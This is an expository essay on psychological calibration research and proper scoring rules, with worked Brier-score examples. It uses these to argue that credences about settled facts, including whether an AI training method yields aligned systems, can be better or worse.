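# Calibration on General-Knowledge Questions and Credences About Settled Facts

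## The question and the argument from trivia

Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. A person who puts 80% on each of many statements is well calibrated at that level if about 80% of those statements are true. Psychologists have measured calibration since at least the 1950s, mostly by having people answer general-knowledge questions, or trivia, and then say how confident they are. Anyone can look up the answers, which were fixed long before the experiment, so the research is relevant to a dispute outside psychology about whether a probability for something already determined can be any good.

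The dispute often comes up in discussions of artificial intelligence. An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers intend. Developers try to achieve this through training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model behaves as they want. A particular training method either produces aligned systems or does not. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.3 that it does seems to be describing a halfway condition that does not exist, and it is hard to see what could make 0.3 a better number than 0.8.

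Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, gave such numbers for three routes to catastrophic misalignment in a talk at the start of 2024, which he recalls in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). The first route was pre-training, the phase in which a model first learns to predict text. He put 5–10% on pre-training alone causing catastrophic misalignment once developers scaled it up far enough. He put 10–15% on later training by reward accidentally selecting for a misaligned persona, and 20–25% on a model becoming an agent with goals of its own because it was rewarded for success at long-running tasks in the world. Almost two years later he had cut the first figure to 1–5%. Whatever is true of pre-training was presumably just as true in 2024, so the revision reflects what Hubinger had learned in between. The doubter asks in what sense the new number could be an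 improvement.

The essay *Not Even Wrong*, from the Cosmos Institute, raises this kind of doubt about "P(doom)", the usual shorthand for a person's probability that AI will wipe out humanity. Someone who says 30% can point to the other 70% if AI goes well, and to the 30% if it goes catastrophically. According to the essay, no observation could settle a disagreement between a person at 95% and a person at 50% either, since both can hold consistent beliefs. The essay's target differs a little from the properties of a training method, because extinction is a future event. But the objection also applies to those properties, and may even be stronger there, since with a future event one can at least say that things might still go either way.

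### Credence and chance

That last thought has a basis in philosophy. David Lewis (*A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, 1980) distinguished two meanings of "probability". A *credence* is a degree of belief. A *chance* is a feature of the world, such as an atom's chance of decaying within the year, and doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Chances change with time. In Lewis's example, you enter a labyrinth at 11:00, tossing a coin at every fork, with a 42% chance of reaching the centre by noon. You stray, and by 11:30 the chance has fallen to 26%. Your luck then improves, and by 11:45 it is 78%. You reach the centre at 11:49, and from then on your chance of reaching it by noon is 100%. *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* attributes to Lewis the general claim that past events have only trivial chances, 0 or 1. Many introductory statistics courses similarly teach that a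 fixed quantity in nature lies in a given range with probability 0 or 1, and we just don't know which.

So if 0.3 reported a chance, it would be false of anything already determined. A credence, however, can reasonably stay between 0 and 1 after the matter is settled. Suppose a friend is waiting outside the labyrinth at half past twelve, knowing the odds you started with but having heard nothing since. The chance that you made it is now 1, but the friend can still reasonably have a credence of 0.42 that you did. In an example from Lewis, your credence changes but your estimate of the earlier chance doesn't. You are certain that a coin tossed at noon was fair, and in the afternoon a fairly reliable witness tells you it fell heads. You remain certain that the chance of heads just before noon was 50%, but the witness's report alone should raise your credence that it fell heads to close to 100%.

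The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* introduces credences as strengths of belief, so that being 80% confident of something is having a credence of 0.8 in it. The scale is the same whatever the belief is about. In the encyclopedia's *Formal Representations of Belief*, a character called Sophia believes that Vienna is the capital of Austria at least twice as strongly as she believes that it will be sunny there tomorrow. Tomorrow's sunshine is a future event, while Vienna's status is a *settled fact*, meaning that the answer is already fixed when Sophia states her credence, whether or not anyone knows it.

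Psychologists who study calibration start from the same idea of probability. In *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of the experiments up to that time, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) treat a probability as a measure of how strongly a person believes something that they have not yet found to be true or false. The matter may have been settled centuries ago, as long as the person does not yet know the answer. They also say that a probability expresses a purely internal state, and that there is no correct probability in the world to compare it with. They nevertheless show how a set of probabilities can be faulty, using the example of a judge who assigns 0.7 to 10,000 independent propositions, of which only 25 turn out to be true. One false proposition at 0.7 would not count against the judge, but 9,975 of them show that the judge's probabilities are badly calibrated.

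### How a trivia credence gets a score

The standing example in Lichtenstein and colleagues is a question about absinthe, which an experimenter can put in several ways:

- **No alternatives.** What is absinthe? The person supplies an answer and then a probability, anywhere from 0 to 1, that it is correct.
- **One alternative.** Absinthe is a precious stone. What is the probability that this is true?
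- **Two alternatives.** Absinthe is (a) a precious stone; (b) a liqueur. The person picks the likelier answer and says how probable it is that the choice is right. Here the number cannot fall below 0.5, since anyone who thought their choice less likely than that should have picked the other one. Or else the experimenter names one of the two answers in advance and asks for its probability, and the person may use the whole scale.
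- **Three or more.** The experimenter adds a Caribbean island and so on, and asks either for the best answer with a probability or for a probability on every option, summing to 1.

Absinthe was already a liqueur when the question was written, and no one's confidence affects that. The item looks just like the question about the training method in that each has one true answer and one false answer. Yet experimenters collect thousands of credences in such answers and draw *calibration curves* from them.

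To draw a calibration curve, an experimenter first collects many probabilities for items whose correct answers the experimenter knows or will soon know. The same procedure therefore works for future events, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. The experimenter then groups the responses by probability, putting all those between 0.60 and 0.69 together, for example. Finally, the experimenter calculates the share of items in each group that were correct and plots it against the group's average stated probability.

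Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman answers 100 two-choice questions and her responses fall into three groups.

| Stated probability | Answers | Average stated | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 20 | 0.52 | 11 | 0.55 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 40 | 0.74 | 26 | 0.65 |
| 0.90–1.00 | 40 | 0.95 | 32 | 0.80 |

Her curve has three points. If she were perfectly calibrated, they would all lie on the diagonal, where the share correct equals the stated probability. The lowest point is close to the diagonal and the other two fall below it, so she is overconfident. Over the whole test, her average confidence is 0.78 and she gets 69% right. Points above the diagonal would have shown underconfidence. The middle group alone is weak evidence, because a few unlucky guesses in 40 answers could produce a gap that size. The top group's result is harder to explain by luck, because she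 missed eight of 40 questions when a confidence of 0.95 implies about two misses.

None of this required the facts about absinthe, or anything else on the test, to be indeterminate. The woman's credences of 0.95 were too high because more than 5% of the answers she gave them to were wrong. A scoring formula can turn the same comparison into a single number, which is lower for better credences.

Defenders of probabilities for one-off questions often make a similar reply using forecasts. Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) asks what is special about the 17% chance that Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, gives to the impeachment of Joe Biden. His answer is partly that things to which they give 17% happen about 17% of the time. If you changed their numbers, by rounding this one to 20% or flipping it to 83%, you would be less well calibrated.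 An oil trader planning around such events would also do better over the long run with Samotsvety's numbers than with random ones. But Alexander's examples are nearly all future events. A doubter could accept his argument about impeachment because the future is still open, but still deny that a settled matter can have a probability of 17%. Trivia questions address this objection because their answers are already settled.

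### The argument, step by step

The argument from trivia has five steps, three of them premises and two of them conclusions:

1. Credences in the answers to trivia questions are credences about settled facts.
2. Researchers can score these credences against the known answers, and the scores separate better credences from worse.
3. So a matter's being settled does not stop a credence about it from being good or bad.
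4. Whether a given training method yields aligned systems is a settled fact.
5. So credences about whether a given training method yields aligned systems can be good or bad.

Step (3) works by counterexample. The doubter relies on a general rule that, where the answer is already fixed, no number strictly between 0 and 1 can be better than another. One clear class of exceptions would refute that rule, and (1) and (2) are meant to show that trivia is such a class. The argument doesn't depend on how well people do at trivia. Even if every person ever tested had been wildly overconfident, (2) would be just as secure, because credences can score badly only if they can be scored.

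Premise (4) introduces alignment, and it matches how people often write about the subject. *How difficult is AI alignment* asks whether current methods will accidentally train deceptive, power-seeking AIs that appear aligned, "or not", and notes that there is no consensus on how hard the problem is. *Ten levels of AI alignment difficulty* treats the difficulty as an unknown that could lie anywhere from very easy to impossible. Both suggest that there is already a fact to discover. But (4) depends heavily on the words "a given training method", and the objections to it mostly concern how much of the method, and of the world in which developers use it, one has to specify before the question has a fixed answer.

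The move to (5) also depends on an unstated assumption that the obstacle removed in (3) is the only one. The obvious candidate for another is the lack of an answer key. The experimenter marks a trivia test against a list of correct answers, but no such list exists yet for the alignment question. Whether this matters depends on what "good or bad" means. Suppose a fire destroys a stack of completed trivia tests before anyone has marked them. It is still natural to say that some of the credences on those tests were better than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a notion of accuracy that fits this reaction. A true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0, and a credence is more accurate the closer it is to that value, whether or not anyone marks it. The Cosmos Institute essay sets a stricter standard, that a probability is useful only if something that happens in the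 world could show it to be mistaken. Someone who accepts that standard will want to know how the world could correct a credence about alignment before granting (5).

### From "can be good" to "is probably good"

Many people who bring up calibration research in arguments about AI want more than (5). They want to know whose numbers to trust, or how far to discount everybody's. That takes a further claim:

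6. People's record on trivia shows how good their credences about alignment are likely to be.

Claim (6) depends on (5), since asking how good a credence is likely to be makes sense only if it can be good or bad. But (5) does not depend on (6), because a person could accept all five steps and still think that a trivia record is a guide only to how someone will do on more trivia.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, illustrate the gap with elections instead of trivia. A forecaster with an excellent record of calling elections announces, without evidence, that aliens will land on Earth within a year. Nobody would or should start expecting aliens, because the question is too unlike the ones on which the forecaster earned the record. The Cosmos Institute essay likewise says that superb calibration on elections gives us no information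 about a person's number for an unprecedented event. These are objections to inferences like (6), and they don't settle whether the forecaster's number is good or bad. In the alien case, most people would say it is bad.

Narayanan and Kapoor also describe two imaginary forecasters. One always states the true probability of an event, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. The first is better by construction, but under one common scoring rule, you would need roughly a hundred million forecasts from each to have a 95% chance of seeing that in their scores. So one forecaster's probabilities can be better than another's even when nobody could realistically collect enough forecasts to show it.

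The two claims therefore need different kinds of support. Claim (5) needs an account of what makes a credence good, plus the example of trivia to show that people can have good credences about settled questions. Claim (6) needs evidence that people who judge their own certainty well on trivia also tend to do so on questions as unlike trivia as alignment is, or at least a reason to think that both use the same ability. Claim (6) also has a version about people in general. If most people are overconfident on trivia, as most of the experiments that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed suggest, then perhaps we should move everybody's alignment credences towards the middle, whatever their individual records. That would need evidence that people are also overconfident about alignment, not just that those who are better calibrated than others on trivia are also better calibrated than others on alignment.

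If (5) is right, Hubinger's credence about pre-training became either better or worse when he lowered it from 5–10% to 1–5%, even if nobody can yet say which. His score on a trivia test would help an outsider decide how far to trust either figure only if (6) is also right.

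## What a score says about a credence

Premise (2) of the argument from trivia is that researchers can score credences against known answers, and that the scores separate better credences from worse. The scoring rule they use most, the Brier score, came from weather forecasting. Brier (1950) introduced it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, where he wrote that meteorologists had been arguing for more than half a century about how to verify forecasts, in large part because they could not agree on a scale of goodness.

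To find the Brier score of one credence, code the statement as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, take the difference between the credence and that number, and square it. With q for the credence and x for the code:

Brier score = (q − x)²

A credence of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false, and lower scores are better. The score for a test is the average over its statements. Published scores are sometimes twice as large because some researchers, including Lichtenstein and colleagues, sum the squared differences for every option in a question.

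The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which depends only on the credence that the person gave to whatever is true:

Logarithmic score = −ln(q) if the statement is true, −ln(1 − q) if it is false

Under the logarithmic rule, a credence of 0.9 scores about 0.11 if the claim is true and 2.30 if it is false, where lower scores are better. Complete certainty in a false claim gets an infinite score. *Scoring Rules*, a chapter of a forecasting course, recommends this rule to readers who will remember only one. Many authors flip the sign so that higher scores are better, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that both conventions are in use.

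Both rules are *proper*, meaning that a person expects the best score by stating the credence they actually hold. Suppose a woman's credence is p and she is thinking of stating q instead. The Brier score she should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Her choice of q affects only (q − p)², which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so she does best by reporting her true credence. Some natural-looking rules don't reward honesty in this way. If an experimenter used the absolute difference between q and x instead of the squared difference, someone with a credence of 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for claiming to be certain.

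Neither formula contains a term for when the fact was fixed. *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982) is about forecasts of future events, and sets x to 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. The algebra is the same if x is set to 1 when "absinthe is a liqueur" is true and 0 when it is false. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) defines a proper scoring rule using an observation drawn from a probability distribution, but p in the two lines above is the woman's own credence, so the fact itself doesn't have to be a matter of chance. She can work out an expected score for absinthe in the same way as for tomorrow's rain, because she doesn't know either answer.

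A doubter can accept all this and still be unimpressed. You can read the last two digits of someone's phone number as a percentage and calculate a Brier score for them, but that doesn't make them a judgment about absinthe. The reply to this objection depends on what makes a score low.

### Calibration and discrimination

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score for a set of answers into three parts. Yates derives this split in two steps. The derivation groups the answers by stated credence. For each answer, f is the stated credence, g is the share correct in its group, and c is the share correct in the whole set.

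Within one group f is constant, while the codes x are ones and zeros that average g. The squared difference between f and x therefore averages

(f − g)² + g(1 − g)

The quantity g(1 − g) is the variance of the codes within the group. Over the whole set their variance is c(1 − c), and this equals the average variance within groups plus the average squared distance between the groups' shares and c. So we can replace the average of g(1 − g) by c(1 − c) minus the average of (g − c)², which gives

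Brier score = c(1 − c) + average of (f − g)² − average of (g − c)²

The averages run over all the answers, so a large group counts for more than a small one. The three terms measure uncertainty, calibration and discrimination. A calibration term of zero is perfect. Discrimination has a minus sign because it helps: a person discriminates well when the answers they mark as likelier really are right more often. (Murphy's name for this term was "resolution".)

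Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a man answers 20 two-choice questions. He puts 0.9 on ten of his answers and gets 7 right, and he puts 0.6 on the other ten and gets 6 right. The squared differences add up to 2.50 for the first group and 2.40 for the second, so his score is 4.90 / 20 = 0.245. This score can be split into three terms. He got 13 of 20 right, so c is 0.65 and the uncertainty term is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. He was 0.2 too confident on half his answers and exactly calibrated on the rest, so the calibration term is half of 0.2², or 0.02. The shares he got right in the two groups, 0.7 and 0.6, each differ from 0.65 by 0.05, so the discrimination term is 0.05², or 0.0025.

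0.245 = 0.2275 + 0.02 − 0.0025

The table shows how he would have scored with the same answers but different credences.

| Credences stated | Uncertainty | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.2275 | 0.02 | 0.0025 | 0.245 |
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.2275 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.225 |
| 0.65 every time | 0.2275 | 0 | 0 | 0.2275 |
| 0.5 every time | 0.2275 | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.25 |

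If he had stated 0.65 every time, the *base rate* of correct answers in the set, he would have been perfectly calibrated but given no information about which answers to trust. He would also have beaten his actual score. His 0.9s and 0.6s carried a little information, but he exaggerated it so much that he lost more on calibration than he gained on discrimination. Lichtenstein and colleagues worried that people in calibration training might discover this trick, and suggested showing trainees all the parts of their score to discourage it. Yates complained in 1982 that research concentrated on calibration, perhaps at the expense of more important qualities.

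Discrimination isn't enough on its own either. Suppose half the statements on a test are true, and a woman assigns 0.1 to every true one and 0.9 to every false one. Her discrimination is perfect, because anyone who knew her habit could reverse her answers and get every statement right, but her Brier score is a very poor 0.81.

The phone digits have nothing to do with the truth, so statements given "90%" would be true about as often as statements given "10%". Over many statements, their Brier score would average about 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 from always saying 0.5. A person can score well below 0.25 over a long test only if their credences are related to the facts, and this is as true of settled facts as of the weather.

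The "uncertainty" term in the split applies even when the facts are settled. In weather forecasting, the term depends on how often it rains. When people choose between two answers and rate their confidence in their choice, it depends only on how many they get right, and Lichtenstein and colleagues propose calling it "knowledge". If the experimenter names one answer in advance and asks for its probability, the term reflects only how the experimenter arranged the true and false options.

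The uncertainty term matters a good deal when we compare people who faced different questions. Yates imagines two diagnosticians with Brier scores of 0.13 and 0.23. The first looks better, but only 10% of the first's patients had the disease, against 45% of the second's. Subtracting the uncertainty terms, 0.09 and 0.2475, leaves 0.04 for the first and −0.0175 for the second, so the second did better relative to the base rate despite having the worse score.

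### Four senses of "good"

A test score describes a set of credences, whereas claim (5) is that a single credence about whether a training method yields aligned systems can be good or bad. People mean at least four things by calling a credence good, and a credence can be good in one of these senses without being good in the others.

*Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) gives a typical question from the research: does Hyderabad or Islamabad have more inhabitants? Most people in the experiments chose Islamabad, but Hyderabad is much larger. A student who knows that Islamabad is a capital and that capitals tend to be big, and who has barely heard of Hyderabad, might assign a probability of 0.8 that Islamabad is larger.

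His credence is *coherent* if it fits with his other credences according to the rules of probability. Leaving ties aside, if he puts 0.8 on the other answer, he should put 0.2 on Hyderabad. Coherence is a weak requirement, since 0.1 and 0.9 would also meet it. Yates points out that a person's forecasts can be consistent with each other and still be useless for predicting what happens.

A credence is *supported by the evidence* if it is a reasonable response to what the person knows. The student's credence of about 0.8 in Islamabad may well be. Suppose a classmate with the same information puts 0.05 on Islamabad because of a dream. The evidence doesn't support her credence, even though it happens to be closer to the truth.

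A person's credence of 0.8 in an answer is *calibrated as part of a set* if about 80% of the answers in the set to which they give 0.8 are correct. This depends on their other answers, and on which of them we count. A set of one answer is no use, because the share of correct answers is either 0 or 1, so any credence in between would fail automatically.

Finally, a credence is *close to the truth* if it is high and the statement is true, or low and the statement is false. Islamabad is the smaller city, so the student's Brier score on this question is 0.64, much worse than the dreamer's 0.0025. The student's 0.8 is far from the truth, though it could still be coherent, well supported and part of a calibrated set.

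Lichtenstein and colleagues take their view that the world contains no correct probability from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who wrote in 1931 that however someone judges the probability of an event, "no experience can prove him right, or wrong". This would defeat claim (5) if a good credence had to equal the correct probability. But we can measure closeness to the truth without a correct probability, by comparing the student's 0.8 with the fact that Islamabad is smaller, which we code as 0.

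Some philosophers have built a theory of rational belief on this comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) traces the theory to James Joyce, who called the relevant quality "gradational accuracy". Joyce, Richard Pettigrew and others treat accuracy as the basic source of a credence's value as a credence, and proper scoring rules as measures of accuracy. On this view, a single credence has an accuracy even if it isn't part of a series.

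The theory's central result connects accuracy with coherence. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.7 that absinthe is a liqueur and 0.5 that it isn't. Her credences add up to 1.2, so they are incoherent. If absinthe is a liqueur, the squared differences between her credences and the truth add up to 0.34, compared with 0.32 for credences of 0.6 and 0.4. If it isn't, the totals are 0.74 and 0.72. She would be closer to the truth with 0.6 and 0.4 either way, and she can know this without knowing what absinthe is. According to the theorem, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is closer to the truth whatever the facts are, while no coherent set has any such alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists de Finetti's later work among the sources for the theorem. So he could deny that experience refutes a coherent credence and still find a use for distance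 from the truth.

Graham Oddie objects to measuring accuracy this way, using the example of Suriname's flag, which has one star. Suppose one person is certain that it has two, and another splits their credence equally between two and three. The first gets a Brier score of 2 and the second gets 1.5, and a lower score is better. Oddie thinks the first person should do better, because two is nearer to one than three is. His objection has some force for questions whose answers lie on a scale, but a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. Philosophers also disagree about whether accuracy can explain why we should follow the evidence. Joyce and Pettigrew think it can, and Meacham disputes this.

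Claim (5) doesn't depend on how that dispute is resolved. If evidential support is a separate virtue, then a credence about a settled fact can be judged by its closeness to the truth and by its support, and we can assess the support before anyone knows the answer. A doubter would have to explain why neither standard applies to settled facts, and the fact that the answer is fixed doesn't explain that. If anything, a fixed answer makes closeness to the truth easier to understand, because there is already a truth to be close to.

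### The objection that only frequencies count

Some doubters refuse to attach probabilities to single cases. *Frequentists* define probability as the frequency of something in a long series, such as the share of deaths in a year among insured men aged forty-one. The mathematician Richard von Mises, a leading frequentist, wrote that the phrase "probability of death" has no meaning when it refers to one person. The statistician George Barnard suggested that people interested in subjective probabilities of single events should read Freud and perhaps Jung.

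The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer used this view to criticize research on overconfidence. Psychologists say that people are biased if only 75% of the answers in which they are 90% confident are right. *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (Gigerenzer 1991) replies that this gap breaks no rule of probability. For a frequentist, the two numbers aren't comparable, because the confidence is about a single answer and the 75% is about a series. Gigerenzer adds that de Finetti, who accepted probabilities for single events, wouldn't generally have called the gap an error either.

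Frequentism doesn't help someone who objects only to credences about settled facts, because it also rejects probabilities for single future events. Von Mises's example of a meaningless question was whether there is a probability that Germany will some day be at war with Liberia. Anyone who accepts a 17% chance of an impeachment already disagrees with him. A frequentist can accept any calibration curve, since each point on it is a frequency, but rejects calling the stated numbers probabilities and calling the gap between them and the observed frequencies a violation of probability theory.

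The fullest philosophical reply is Vranas's (2000) *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, which argues that "single cases have no probability" is ambiguous. If "probability" means a long-run frequency, the sentence is true but irrelevant, because nobody thought that a confidence was a frequency. If it means a degree of confidence, the sentence is false, because people do have degrees of confidence in single statements, and these can obey the mathematical rules of probability. Even if frequentists reserve the word "probability" for frequencies, it would still be unreasonable to be highly confident both that absinthe is a liqueur and that it isn't.

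Vranas also thinks the apples-and-oranges complaint misdescribes the experiments. Researchers compare a frequency with a level of confidence that a person has used for many answers, not with the person's confidence in one answer, so both sides of the comparison involve a series of answers.

To argue that miscalibration is a fault, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists whose work Gigerenzer was criticising, gave the example of a surgeon who tells patients that she is 99% confident of a complete recovery and is right 75% of the time. Her patients have reason to be upset. Gigerenzer told Vranas that a few reasonable examples can't justify a general norm. Vranas answers that they shift the burden of proof, but he concedes that surgery is unlike a trivia test and that the example doesn't directly show that overconfidence on trivia is an error. That seems right, because it is hard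 to say what anyone loses by being too sure of the answer to a trivia question about Islamabad.

The medical examples nevertheless matter here, because doctors often have to act on credences about settled facts. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a patient who has one of two conditions, where the best treatment changes once the probability of the first condition passes 0.4. A doctor who says 0.45, but would say 0.35 if better calibrated, chooses the wrong treatment. Which condition the patient has is already settled, but the doctor still has to choose a treatment.

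Gigerenzer's best evidence that people distinguish single cases from series comes from experiments in which he and his colleagues asked for both. In one, 80 people had an average confidence of 67% in their answers and got 52% right. After each batch of 50 questions the experimenters asked how many the person thought they had got right, and the estimates averaged 52%, almost exactly the truth. Gigerenzer concludes that the "bias" disappears once we compare frequencies with frequencies. (His theory is that the two judgments draw on memories of different things.)

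By the rules of probability, the number of answers you should expect to have right is the sum of your credences in them. Someone with an average credence of 0.67 in 50 answers should expect 33 or 34 right, but these people on average expected 26. Unless they changed their minds between the two questions, their opinions were inconsistent. Someone who held both opinions at once and bet accordingly would pay $33.50 for 50 tickets that each pay $1 if a particular answer is right, and would accept $26 for a promise to pay out $1 per right answer. Whatever her real score, the payouts would cancel and she would lose $7.50. This is a fault by de Finetti's own standard, and we can find it without an answer key. She would lose the money even if, as a strict frequentist can insist, the rules of probability don't apply to her levels of confidence.

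Gigerenzer's considered view may be milder than many of his readers supposed. He told Vranas that he did not mean to claim that frequentism is true or that no norms apply to judgments about single cases. He objected that psychologists had taken particular norms for granted. It is fair to ask for an argument for those norms, and the betting and accuracy arguments are attempts to provide one.

### What one answer can show, and what a hundred can

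If a single credence can be close to the truth, then we can tell from a single answer which of two credences was closer, though we usually need more answers to tell whose judgment to trust next time.

Suppose Ann puts 0.9 on a statement and Ben puts 0.6 on it, and you start with even odds on which of them has the better judgment. If the statement turns out true, Ann gave that outcome 1.5 times the probability Ben did, so the odds become 1.5 to 1 in her favour, or 60%. If it turns out false, Ann gave that outcome 0.1 and Ben gave it 0.4, so the odds become 4 to 1 in his favour, or 80%. The logarithmic score measures the same evidence, since the difference between their scores is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the outcome.

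The evidence is lopsided because Ann took the bigger risk. A confident person gains a little each time they are right and loses a lot when they are wrong. Hubinger's revised credence about pre-training shows the same asymmetry. The midpoints of his old and new ranges are 0.075 and 0.03. If pre-training alone turns out not to cause catastrophic misalignment, which is the likelier outcome by either number, that will favour the new number by only 1.05 to 1. If it does cause it, that will favour the old number by 2.5 to 1.

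The ratios from unrelated questions multiply. The man who put 0.9 on ten answers got 7 right, and we can ask whether 0.6 would have suited those answers better. The seven right answers favour 0.9 by about 17 to 1, and the three wrong ones favour 0.6 by 64 to 1. Together they favour 0.6 by a little under 4 to 1, which is about as much evidence as we got about Ann and Ben from one false statement.

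A miscalibrated judge can look perfectly calibrated even on a 100-question test. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated a judge who says 0.2 when she should say 0.35, and 0.8 when she should say 0.7. In their preliminary results, she had up to a 50% chance of doing so. A rough calculation suggests why such errors are hard to detect. If she says 0.8 on 50 questions, she will get about 35 right, while a calibrated judge would get about 40. But luck alone commonly moves her total by about three in either direction.

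This made it hard to train people to be better calibrated. With too few questions per session, a trainer might tell an overconfident person that she was underconfident and make her calibration worse. Lichtenstein and colleagues estimated that a course of eight sessions would need 800 to 1,600 questions. Most of the experiments they reviewed got enough data by pooling many people's answers. A pooled curve is much steadier than an individual's, but pooling an overconfident person with an underconfident one can produce a curve that looks well calibrated even though neither person is.

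## Confidence in two-choice trivia answers

Psychologists have gathered most of their evidence about calibration on settled facts by asking people to pick one of two answers and give their confidence in it, from 50% to 100%. Lichtenstein and colleagues call this the *half-range* method. Experimenters usually explain the scale in a few lines. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) told people that 0.6 means about 6 chances in 10 of being correct, that 1.0 means absolute certainty, and that 0.5 is the right number for a pure guess.

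A half-range response is a credence in the statement "the answer I chose is correct", as Yates, Zhu and colleagues (1989) note in *Probability Judgment Accuracy*. This might be an objection to premise (1), that credences in trivia answers are credences about settled facts, since the number may only express how good the person thinks they are at quizzes and have little to do with absinthe. The *full-range* method avoids this problem because the experimenter picks the answer to be rated. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which 131 people judged 100 two-choice items this way. Their calibration was very poor, about equally so at both ends of the scale. Too many of the statements they thought likely were false, and too many they thought unlikely were true. So people are too sure about the facts themselves, as well as about their own quiz answers.

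The choice of confidence scale may affect the scores. Nemestothy (2024), in *Confidence and Accuracy*, tested several scales on 232 people and found better Brier scores with the half-range scale than with the full-range one. Earlier studies disagree about which is better, so small differences between experiments that used different scales may not be meaningful.

### The typical curve

In a 1977 study by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, which Yates and colleagues cite as typical, people were 72.4% confident on average and got 63.8% of the answers right. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) describes the calibration curve that such experiments usually produce. People are right about 60% of the time when they say they are 70% confident, about 75% of the time when they say 90%, and about 80% of the time when they say they are certain.

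For the argument from trivia, it matters more that this curve rises than that it is too low. People are right more often when they say 90% than when they say 70%, so their confidence about settled facts carries some information. They can partly tell what they know from what they are guessing, but they exaggerate the difference. The exaggeration is regular enough that someone who had never seen the questions could make the stated probabilities more accurate by reading every 90% as 75%.

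The early samples were small and unusual. Lichtenstein and colleagues compare the calibration curves of 40 armed forces personnel at the Defense Intelligence School, 19 employees of the Oregon Research Institute and a group of British undergraduates. One question was whether *Playboy* or *Time* had the larger circulation in 1970. All three groups were severely overconfident, and their curves were very similar.

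Egan (2024), in *The UK public is overconfident*, tested 2,024 adults chosen to be roughly representative of the UK population. Each person judged 30 statements true or false and gave a confidence from 50% to 100%. On average they were 83.0% confident and got 67.7% right. For example, 54% correctly answered that Will Smith won the 2022 Oscar for Best Actor, but average confidence on that item was 74%.

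Egan's gap of 15 percentage points is nearly twice the gap in the 1977 study, though people got a similar share of the answers right. It isn't clear why. Egan paid a flat fee, and half the respondents finished the survey within about eight minutes, so some may not have thought hard about how confident they were. Age could be another reason, since many earlier experiments used students. Egan classed 84% of people aged 55 and over as overconfident, compared with 73% of those aged 18 to 24.

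In the whole sample, Egan counts 81% of people as overconfident, 16% as well calibrated and 3% as underconfident, with a margin of five points either way. The 16% figure is probably too low. With only 30 statements, a person's share of right answers commonly varies by about eight points through luck, so even a perfectly calibrated person would fall outside the margin roughly half the time. But luck would put about as many people below the margin as above it, so it can't explain a split of 81 to 3.

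*Do opinion leaders know more?*, a 2026 study of knowledge about agriculture, found a milder imbalance among 2,022 people. About 52% were overconfident, 29% were underconfident, and nearly a fifth were within five points of perfect calibration. The survey had only nine statements, so one answer could change a person's score by 11 percentage points, which makes its classifications of individuals even less informative than Egan's.

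Some measures show underconfidence instead. In *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* (2023), 59 people estimated on average that they had got 5.92 of 10 general-knowledge questions right, when they had got 6.64. Gigerenzer and his colleagues had also found no overconfidence when they asked people to estimate their total number of correct answers. The people in the 2023 study overestimated their score on three reasoning problems, estimating 2.41 correct on average when they had got 1.86.

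Average confidence also rises with average accuracy from one test to another, but by less than accuracy does. Across 16 experiments and sub-experiments by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, the correlation between the two was 0.91, but accuracy ranged from 43% to 92% while mean confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. This pattern of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones is called the hard–easy effect. It also appears clearly in the 2024 *Normative study of 500 general-knowledge of true-false questions for Russian young adults*.

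### Certainty, odds and bets

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published experiments in 1977 on answers that people were sure of, using several kinds of question and ways of responding. According to Koriat and colleagues' summary of the results, people were wrong about 20% of the time when they claimed absolute certainty. The logarithmic score gives each of those errors an infinite penalty.

Researchers sometimes ask for odds instead of probabilities. Fischhoff and Slovic (1978), in *A Little Learning*, explain that people tend to round probabilities to a few favourites, such as 0.6 and 0.7, but do this less with odds. Odds also make differences near certainty easier to see. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 look almost the same, but they correspond to odds of 99 to 1 and 999 to 1. Someone who gives odds of 1,000 to 1 on each of many answers should expect about one mistake in a thousand.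 If a fifth of a person's "certain" answers are wrong, odds of 4 to 1 would have been about right.

Changing the response format doesn't seem to improve calibration. The armed forces personnel expressed their confidence on 50 questions as both probabilities and odds, and the format made no difference to their calibration.

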